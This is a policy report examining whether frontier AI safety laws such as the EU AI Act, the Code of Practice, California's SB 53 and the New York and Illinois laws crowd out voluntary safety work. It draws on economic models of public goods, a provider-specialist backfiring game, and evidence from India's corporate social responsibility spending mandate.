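# Does Complying with AI Regulation Crowd Out Safety Work Beyond It?

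## What AI law requires of frontier developers and what they do beyond it

AI safety regulation is law that requires companies to find and limit the harm their AI systems could do. Most of it is new. The European Union's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025, California's first law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Several of the companies covered by these laws were already voluntarily testing new models for dangerous abilities, publishing policies on when they would hold a model back, and letting outsiders look for flaws before release.

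A law that sets a minimum for safety work requires companies that were doing less to do more. Its effect on companies that were already exceeding the minimum is harder to predict. They may carry on as before, do even more to stand out, or decide that the minimum is now enough.

Here, the legal minimum is the least a company must do to comply with a rule, and beyond-compliance effort is safety work that no rule in force requires of that company. Leaders are companies whose effort was above the minimum before the rule, and laggards are those whose effort was below it. The minimum works as a floor if it raises laggards' effort without lowering leaders' effort, and as a ceiling if leaders' effort falls toward it. A rule crowds out beyond-compliance effort if it causes that effort to fall, and crowds it in if it causes that effort to rise.

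Suppose one company puts 10 units of effort into safety, another puts in 2, and a new law requires 5. If the law acts as a floor, the first company stays at 10 and the second rises to 5, so the total increases from 12 to 15. If it acts as a ceiling, both end up at 5 and the total falls to 10, even though the second company has more than doubled its effort. Both companies comply in either case, so a regulator who only counts breaches can't tell whether the law is acting as a floor or a ceiling.

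A new law can also make work beyond compliance appear to fall when the company has changed nothing. Before the law, all 10 of the leader's units were beyond compliance. The day after, only 5 are, because the law now requires the other 5. This relabelling shouldn't count as crowding out. A fair comparison looks at whether the 5 units above the new minimum shrink or grow once the rule applies. Some of those 5 may be a compliance margin, which a company keeps above the minimum so that chance variation does not put it in breach.

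All of this assumes that we can identify the legal minimum. That is hard for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude), because the laws mostly require a developer to have a procedure and follow it, but leave much of the procedure's content to the developer.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices outright, puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants or scores exams, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Its parts apply from different dates, and in July 2026 lawmakers moved some of those dates back with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. This is the timetable as it now stands:

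| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, among them social scoring and harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling chatbots and AI-made content |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
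| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit and education (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because both the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that were to enforce the rules were late. But the high-risk rules concern particular uses of AI. The Act affects frontier developers mainly through its duties for general-purpose models, and the omnibus did not change the dates for those.

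Those duties were law for a year before anyone could fine a company for ignoring them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes that year as one of "technical compliance dialogues". During it, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, received information from developers and discussed how they assess and reduce risk. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to compel developers to cooperate. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

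### Duties for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice

The Act's first set of duties applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results. It also requires information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data. Little of this is safety work as this report uses the term, although a regulator can check the documentation.

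A second layer applies only to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives as examples large-scale harm from chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, from cyberattacks, from manipulation and from loss of control over a model. The size test is the computing work that went into training: 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model case by case, as Third Way notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models*. For these models *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adds four duties. The provider must

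- evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify which tests a developer must run, what level of risk is too high, or what kind of attacker its cybersecurity must withstand. A developer reading only the Act would have a hard time telling how much it must do to comply.

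The Code of Practice is supposed to fill the gap. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter commits to writing a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In the framework, the company defines in advance what would make a risk acceptable. For each new model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them and compares the results with its own criteria. It proceeds with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. It also reports on the model to the AI Office.

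METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted an example of such a document, the *Safety and Security Framework*. In it, the developer measures risk against tiers fixed beforehand, adds a safety margin for measurement error, and seeks independent verification of the highest-stakes decisions. The Code leaves a real company considerable room to write something much thinner, or stricter.

Under a principle in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The minimum can therefore rise over time. When a leading developer invents a better test or safeguard and others adopt it, work that once went beyond compliance can become something the Code requires of everyone, including the inventor.

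The Code is voluntary, and signing it is one way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Signing gives only limited protection, because only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a company complies, and no such standard exists yet for these models. The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 describe the codes as having "limited legal effect" for this reason. A commitment in the Code therefore falls between a legal duty and a promise, and any list of what the law requires has to treat it that way.

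Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either. All of them still have to comply with the Act if they sell their models in Europe.

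The highest fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. The fixed sum therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The AI Office can also order a provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. Christoph adds that the Commission's guidelines offer more trust to signatories of the Code, while companies outside it can expect more frequent and more detailed questions.

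### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers only the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and the count includes later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

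SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Work on lesser harms, such as small-scale fraud or damage to a single user's mental health, goes beyond compliance with SB 53.

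*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a clause-by-clause summary by the LessWrong writer tlevin, sets out the duties of a large developer. It must

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any change to it, with reasons, within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of the part that outside evaluators played in them;
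- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days (the Future of Privacy Forum adds that the limit is 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury);
- give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and not retaliate against them;
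- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it manages that risk.

The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" several topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of third-party assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them can run it.) Describing an approach is a loose requirement, so a developer that makes little use of third-party assessors could probably say so in its framework and still comply.

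The strictest part of the law is the duty to follow the framework once it exists. A company that breaks its own published framework violates the law, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In effect, each company writes a large part of its own legal minimum. An ambitious framework sets a high minimum only for the company that wrote it, and that company can later lower the minimum if it publishes the new version and its reasons by the deadline.

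This makes beyond-compliance effort harder to define, because once a developer writes a promise into its framework, keeping that promise is compliance, even if no law required what it promised. Only the decisions to write the promise and to leave it in the framework are voluntary. Researchers looking for crowding out in California should therefore track revisions to the frameworks at least as closely as breaches of them.

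Its drafters meant the law to work this way. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as relying on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The drawback is that California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

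SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, to have safeguards in place before training began, and to undergo an independent audit every year. For a first violation, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later violations 30 percent. SB 53 dropped all of these provisions. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, so the fine for a single violation would be small for such a company, though the violation might also damage its reputation.

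California has since added to SB 53 without changing the minimum requirements for developers. Moses lists one law that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another that will require anyone who audits AI to register from 2029. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. An executive order of September 2026 directed state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and emergency shutdown, among other things.

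### New York and Illinois

The other two state laws follow California's pattern. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey supports this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up with.

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and then overhauled it. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines incident reporting with a new oversight office, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The legislature's original version also required audits. That requirement was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show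 Your Work* (2026).

Illinois brought back the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California. The duties on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers take effect on 1 January 2027, and those on the framework and the audit on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

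The Illinois auditors will check whether a company kept the promises it made in its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center. This makes it harder for a company to publish a strict framework and quietly ignore it. But it does nothing about weak frameworks, so a company worried about the audit can make it easier to pass by promising less.

More states may follow, since Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites these bills as signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. But Congress could override the state laws, which would remove much of the minimum that US law requires.

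### What the law covers and what it leaves to developers

The table below compares the main safety practices that frontier developers adopted voluntarily with the legal texts as of December 2026. "Yes" means that the AI Act or SB 53 already requires the largest developers to follow the practice. "In part" means that a law requires a company only to describe the practice, that only the Code calls for it, or that the duty has not started yet.

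| Practice | Does law require it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | SB 53; signatories of the Code must also write one |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Yes | Article 55; SB 53 requires a published summary of the assessments |
| Publishing a safety report with each new model | Yes | SB 53 |
| Reporting serious incidents to a public authority | Yes | Article 55 and SB 53 |
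| Outside review | In part | The Code, with exceptions; SB 53 requires disclosure only; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Conditional pauses | In part | The Code, by the company's own criteria; in California, only if the company's framework contains one |
| Protecting model weights against state attackers | In part | Article 55 requires "adequate" security; SB 53 requires a description; neither text specifies state attackers |
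| Limits on internal use | In part | SB 53 requires assessment and regular summaries, but no limit; EU coverage is uncertain |
| Safety research, and sharing its results | No | None |

The practices marked "yes" are mostly testing and disclosure to the public or the authorities. They were the easiest to write into law because leading developers had already shown what a framework or a model report looks like. A developer that had published both before 2026 can meet much of the new minimum through the relabelling described earlier, while one that had not has more to do.

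Requirements for outside review are weaker than they appear. The recital behind Article 55, which the European Commission reproduces as *Recital 114*, provides for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", so the Act itself lets a company do its own. The Code goes further by committing signatories to use independent evaluators, unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the United States, no developer has to let an outsider test a model. The forthcoming Illinois audit will check compliance, and an auditor could complete it without assessing whether the model is dangerous.

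A conditional pause is a promise to stop training or withhold a model if tests show a danger that the company can't yet contain. The Code comes close to requiring one, since signatories may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but each signatory decides what "acceptable" means, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and to take account of its safeguards when it decides on release. It requires a halt only if the developer's own framework promises one, and the developer can amend that promise. Of all the practices in the table, a conditional pause is probably the most expensive to maintain while competitors move ahead, and it has little legal support.

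It is unclear what "adequate" security requires, because stopping the intelligence service of a large state costs far more than stopping ordinary criminals or disloyal employees. The Code has each signatory define which attackers its security is meant to defeat. It lists outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", which a strict regulator could interpret to include states. METR's example framework aims for at least level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 addresses criminal groups and insiders, and only levels 4 and 5 address the operations of capable states. The European Commission also accepts in its *General FAQ* that signatories may need time to put the Code's cybersecurity measures in place. A developer that builds defences against state attackers today is therefore doing so mostly by choice.

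Internal use has become a safety question because developers can run a powerful model on their own research and code long before any customer sees it. Of the two jurisdictions, California is clearer on this. A large developer there must say how it manages the risk that a model used internally evades oversight, and it must send the state regular summaries, but it does not have to limit internal use in any way.

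The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. It normally exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A frontier model used for months to speed up its developer's own research could arguably be either covered or excluded. The Code narrows this possible gap in coverage for its signatories, because its test of acceptable risk applies to using a model as well as to releasing it.

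Safety research is the only practice in the table with no legal basis. It includes work on why models deceive, how to read their internal workings, and how to supervise systems that may come to outperform their supervisors. The duty to evaluate with state-of-the-art methods creates some demand for better tests, and a company may do research to meet it, but all other safety research is voluntary. No law requires developers to publish how many people or how much computing power they give to this research, so a company could halve the effort and the documents it must publish might look the same as the year before.

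## How a legal minimum could change effort above it

Take a single company that decides how much effort to put into safety without regard to what other companies do. Call its effort *s*, and suppose the company chooses *s* to make this payoff as large as possible:

*b*·*s* − (*c*/2)·*s*²

The first term is the benefit. Each unit of effort is worth *b* to the company because it prevents accidents, reassures customers, attracts staff or satisfies managers who care about safety for its own sake. The second term is the cost, which grows faster than effort because a company will usually do the cheap and easy safety work first. One more unit of effort adds *b* to the benefit and about *c*·*s* to the cost, so the company keeps adding effort until *c*·*s* equals *b*, which happens at *s* = *b*/*c*.

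Suppose a law sets a minimum *m*, with penalties large enough that everyone complies. A company with *b*/*c* below *m* would like to do less than the law requires, so it does exactly *m*. A company with *b*/*c* above *m* already complies, so its best choice does not change. Effort under the law is therefore the larger of *m* and *b*/*c*.

In this model, the legal minimum is always a floor. A leader's best choice depends only on *b* and *c*, and the law changes neither, so leaders make the same effort whether the minimum is lax or nearly as high as their current level. Anyone who argues that a minimum will reduce leaders' effort has to explain how it lowers *b* or raises *c*.

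In this example, *c* = 1 and *m* = 4. The leader has *b* = 6 and the laggard has *b* = 2. The last column of the table shows what happens if the rule also lowers the leader's *b* by 2, perhaps because customers who used to pay extra for an unusually careful company now think legal compliance is good enough.

| | No rule | Rule leaves *b* alone | Rule removes 2 of the leader's *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
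| Leader's effort | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Laggard's effort | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The average in the last column is 4, the same as without the rule. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the law had no effect, even though the laggard doubled its effort and the leader cut its effort by a third.

The change in the average depends on how much of the leader's *b* the rule removes. If it removed only 1, the leader would settle at 5 and the average would be 4.5. If it removed 3, the leader would want to drop to 3, but the law would hold it at 4, so the minimum also limits crowding out. The change also depends on the mix of companies. With one leader and three laggards, the average rises from 3 to 4 even if the leader falls to the minimum.

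A rise in *c* can have the same effect. If compliance paperwork takes engineers' time away from further safety work and raises *c* from 1 to 1.5, the leader again falls from 6 to 4. But *c* could also fall, and *b* could rise. Testing tools that a company builds to comply may make further testing easier, and if *c* fell to 0.75, the leader would rise to 8. *b* might rise if leaders work harder to stand out once the laggards have closed part of the gap, as some economic models of quality competition predict, or if chance variation in results makes it risky to stay close to the minimum. We can't tell from theory alone which of these effects is largest.

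### Whose effort protects the public

The average is a good measure of safety only if a unit of effort does the same good whichever company makes it, which is often not the case. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually treated the supply of a public good (something that benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it) as the sum of what each person contributes. He also described a weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets the smallest individual contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which everyone gets the largest.

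Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these cases with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work that went into it, total effort matters. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, the city's safety depends on the least diligent builder. If there are several walls, one behind another, the city's safety depends only on the highest.

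AI safety has examples of both extremes. Someone who wants a model's help with building a weapon can try several models and use whichever one refuses least, so the public is only about as safe as the least careful developer makes it. In the table, the lowest effort rises from 2 to 4 under both versions of the rule, and the leader's decline barely reduces protection against this kind of threat.

Research is closer to a best-shot good. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, and publishes it, every other developer can use it. The benefit therefore depends on the highest effort, which stays at 6 if the rule doesn't change *b* and falls to 4 if it does. Raising the laggard from 2 to 4 doesn't make up for that fall, because the laggard was never going to produce the best research. This holds only if the leader shares what it finds, since a method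 that stays inside one company protects only that company's users.

Most practices fall between Hirshleifer's two extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) analyses these intermediate cases as "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. Misuse of models is probably a weaker-link problem, since not every attacker will find the least guarded model and a careful developer stops some attackers.

Current AI laws fit this division fairly well, though perhaps by accident. Their minimums mostly cover testing, disclosure and incident reporting, where bringing laggards up to the minimum helps a lot. They leave out safety research, where the leaders' extra effort is most valuable. If these laws do lower leaders' *b*, the loss may therefore occur in work that no regulator measures.

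These categories also affect how companies respond to one another, which the basic model leaves out. In Varian's version, each company values a shared outcome and bears the cost of its own effort. If the outcome depends on total effort, the company with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. If it depends on the least careful company, no company gains from doing more than that one, so they all match the effort of the company with the lowest ratio.

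In the total-effort case, a legal minimum crowds out some of the leader's effort without changing anyone's values. Suppose the leader wants total effort to reach 8 and doesn't mind who supplies it. The laggard would be content with less, so it supplies nothing and the leader supplies all 8. If a law then requires at least 3 from each, the laggard supplies 3, the leader cuts back to 5, and the total is still 8. Any minimum up to 4 leaves the total unchanged, and a higher one raises it. In the basic model's terms, the laggard's compulsory effort has reduced the value of another unit from the leader.

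In the weakest-link case, a legal minimum can act as a ceiling without doing harm. Varian shows that if the law sets a standard of due care at the level that is best for both parties together, it can lead both to choose exactly that level. Neither goes higher, because extra effort would add no protection. The standard also solves a coordination problem, since without it both parties could settle on any of a range of lower levels, each waiting for the other to do more.

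Real companies are less calculating than this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. But their experiments, in which participants moved one after another, strongly confirmed the predicted ranking, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. If safety research is a best-shot good, most developers will probably leave it to a few, and the total will depend heavily on what those few decide. Some frontier developers do more than others even on weakest-link practices, which suggests that they value something besides the shared outcome, such as their own reputation.

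Free riding is easier when companies act one after another. In Varian's total-effort case, the company that moves first can do nothing and leave the next one to make up the difference. Reliability is never higher when companies move in turn than when they choose at the same time, and it is sometimes lower.

### When one company builds on another's model

Much of the AI industry works in this kind of sequence. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and another company adapts it for a hospital, a bank or a law firm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, ask what a legal minimum does to such a chain. Their model has a provider, which makes the general-purpose model, and a specialist, which turns it into a product. The game has four steps:

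1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The provider chooses how safe and how capable to make its model, and pays for that work.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much safety and performance to add, at its own expense.
4. The product goes on sale. Its revenue rises with both safety and performance, and the two companies split it in fixed shares.

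Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

An earlier version of the paper, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), also solves a simpler game in which the companies choose only how much safety to add. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns 1 unit of revenue, the companies split revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, the specialist earns 0.5 for each unit it adds and stops at 0.25, where adding more would cost more than it brings in. The provider faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The product therefore has a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of about 0.19.

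Now the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49, just below its current level of 0.5. The provider can then cut its own contribution to zero, so the specialist has to supply all 0.49 itself or leave the market. It stays because its profit is still just above zero. The provider collects half the revenue at no cost, which raises its profit to about 0.25. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than without the rule, an outcome Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

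Before the rule, the provider would have lost money by contributing nothing, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and the product would have earned half as much. The rule prevents that loss. In the basic model, each unit of the provider's effort used to make the product one unit safer, so the provider's *b* was 0.5. Once the specialist is only just meeting its minimum, an extra unit from the provider saves the specialist some work without making the product safer. Revenue doesn't change, so the provider's *b* is zero.

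Laufer uses a restaurant analogy in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). If a law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers would have reason to relax their own quality controls.

The table applies the formulas of the safety-only game to several rules, with revenue still split equally.

| Provider's minimum | Specialist's minimum | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Safety of product | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
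|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule on the specialist alone backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by letting the product fall to the minimum, so nothing changes. The worst case is just above 0.375, where the product loses almost a quarter of its safety. At 0.5 or higher, the rule can't backfire, because the specialist has to comply and the required level is at least as high as the unregulated one. Laufer and colleagues prove this in a version from June 2025. They also prove that a rule backfires only when the specialist does exactly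 what the law requires.

But a product can become safer while the provider does less. If the law requires an effort of at least 0.6 from the specialist, the provider cuts its own effort from 0.25 to 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist in business. In this example, the provider's effort stays below its unregulated level for every specialist minimum from 0.375 to about 0.93. The provider has no legal minimum of its own here, so all its effort is beyond compliance. The rule crowds out all of that effort when the specialist's minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5, and less of it as the minimum rises from there. Laufer and colleagues use "backfiring" for the narrower case in which the specialist's extra work doesn't make up for the provider's reduced effort.

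The last row of the table shows a rule that helps everyone. With minimums of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third. The companies could have agreed on these levels without a law, but the agreement would not have held, because each company pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the revenue from it. If the provider had kept its promise and added 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. The provider would have foreseen this and not added 0.5. The law makes both promises credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

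A strict rule on the provider alone also makes the product safer, though at the provider's expense. The specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so each extra unit the law requires from the provider makes the product one unit safer. But if the minimum exceeds about 0.68, the provider loses money and leaves the market.

In the full game, where companies also choose performance, Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one possible rule backfires whenever costs are quadratic (the form used here) and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. The proof covers cases in which safety work makes performance somewhat more expensive. They also use a computer to solve nearly 50,000 games in which the companies bargain over their shares of revenue. Some rules still reduce safety in these games, but only within a narrow range, and the loss is modest.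 A wider range of rules raises both companies' profits.

The provider's share of revenue affects the width of the harmful range. In the safety-only game, if the provider receives 20 percent of revenue, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5. If it receives 80 percent, the range starts at about 0.30. A provider that keeps most of the revenue therefore has more opportunity to free-ride.

The result depends on several assumptions, one being that the market rewards safety. If companies would do no safety work without a rule, no rule can reduce it. The provider must also move first and know that the specialist will comply. Finally, the analysis assumes there is only one provider. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between providers could weaken the effect, since specialists would prefer a provider whose model needs less work to meet the minimum. Several large developers sell comparable models,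 so this could matter a good deal in practice.

The most questionable assumption may be that the specialist can replace whatever the provider leaves out. A company that makes software for summarising medical notes can check the summaries for errors and add human review. But it can't easily find a hidden flaw in the underlying model, and it can't stop thieves from copying the model's weights from the provider's servers. If the provider cut its effort on risks like these, no specialist could make up for it.

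Laufer and colleagues present no data on AI companies and describe their results as possibilities rather than measurements. They compare their model to delivery work, where Amazon has denied liability for fatal crashes involving its contractors while its own policies put those contractors under financial and managerial pressure. In both cases, a large company leaves a duty to smaller ones further down the chain. But the example doesn't show that a weak rule backfired by causing Amazon to do less than it would have done under no rule.

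### The order of the EU's rules

The EU has regulated model providers before most downstream uses, because its high-risk rules don't start until December 2027. In the model, this is the safer order. A rule that covers only the provider changes nothing if the minimum is below what the provider already does, and makes the product safer if it is higher. A weak rule that covers only specialists, however, can make the product less safe.

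Adding a minimum for downstream specialists when the provider already has one can backfire. Suppose the law first requires 0.1 from the provider, which already contributes 0.25 and continues to do so. Later, the law also requires specialists to sell products with safety of at least 0.45. The provider now earns more by dropping to its own unchanged minimum of 0.1, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

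A strict enough minimum for the provider prevents this. If the provider's minimum is 0.1, downstream minimums between 0.395 and 0.5 backfire. At 0.2, the range shrinks to between 0.455 and 0.5, and at 0.25, the level the provider would have chosen anyway, it disappears. So regulating providers first helps in the long run only if their minimum has reached the level they already meet by the time the downstream rules apply.

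It isn't clear whether the AI Act meets this condition. Its duty to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods could keep the minimum close to what leading developers do, but its duty to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity is vague enough that it could leave the minimum far below that. How the Commission enforces the Act before December 2027 will probably matter more than the Act's text.

The model also assumes that the regulator announces every rule before anyone acts. In Europe, providers already know roughly what the high-risk rules will require of their customers, and an AI model they train in 2027 may still be on sale when those rules take effect. A provider that plans to rely on its customers' compliance could therefore start cutting back its own safety work before then.

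However, the high-risk rules cover only some uses, and a provider sells the same general-purpose model to many kinds of customers. If the provider made the model less safe because recruitment companies must now do more, it would lose revenue from every customer without that duty. That should weaken the temptation to cut safety work, unless the provider can cut only the work that serves regulated customers, such as testing for bias in hiring.

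California's SB 53 places duties on frontier developers but not on the companies that build on their models. In the Laufer model, a law of this kind can't backfire, however weak it is. Such a law could still crowd out developers' effort in the other ways the basic model allows, by lowering *b* or raising *c*.

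## India's spending mandate and the reward for standing out

The most direct test of whether a legal minimum leads companies already above it to do less comes from Indian company law. Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013 set a minimum for larger companies' spending on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which includes causes such as education, health and the environment. The minimum was 2 percent of a company's average profit over the previous three years, and some companies were already spending more when the law took effect in April 2014. The law suits the question unusually well because the minimum and a company's effort can be measured in the same unit, whereas nobody can quantify how far a frontier developer exceeds the requirements of Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

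The law applies to any company with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), and to some others with large sales or net worth. At first, a company could spend less than the 2 percent if its board explained why (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016, *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*), and most of the largest companies did so in the first year. The government tightened the rule in 2021, and money that a company fails to spend within three years now goes to a state fund.

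### What leaders and laggards did

Most Indian companies did not have to publish their CSR spending before the law, but the securities regulator had ordered the 100 largest to do so. Dharmapala and Khanna collected these disclosures by hand and found 55 profitable companies with figures for both the last year before the law and the first year under it.

| | 10 companies at 2 percent or more before the law | 45 companies below 2 percent | All 55 |
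|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of profit, year before | 2.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Average share of profit, first year under the law | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Total spending, year before (billion rupees) | 16.4 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Total spending, first year under the law (billion rupees) | 13.0 | 22.6 | 35.6 |

The leaders' spending fell about two-thirds of the way to the minimum. Their cut of 3.4 billion rupees offset 40 percent of the laggards' increase, but total spending still rose by about a sixth. If a rupee for a village school does the same good whoever gives it, the overall increase is a success. The same pattern could be a loss for a best-shot good such as safety research, where the outcome depends on the best single effort, because the highest spenders cut back.

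Ten companies over two years is weak evidence, and there was no control group because the law covered every large company. *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) examines five years before and after the mandate, and compares high spenders that the law covered with high spenders that it did not. *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) gives the main figures. Companies that had spent less than 2 percent of profit raised their average spending from 0.7 percent to 2.2 percent, and those that had spent more cut theirs from 10.8 percent to 3.6 percent.

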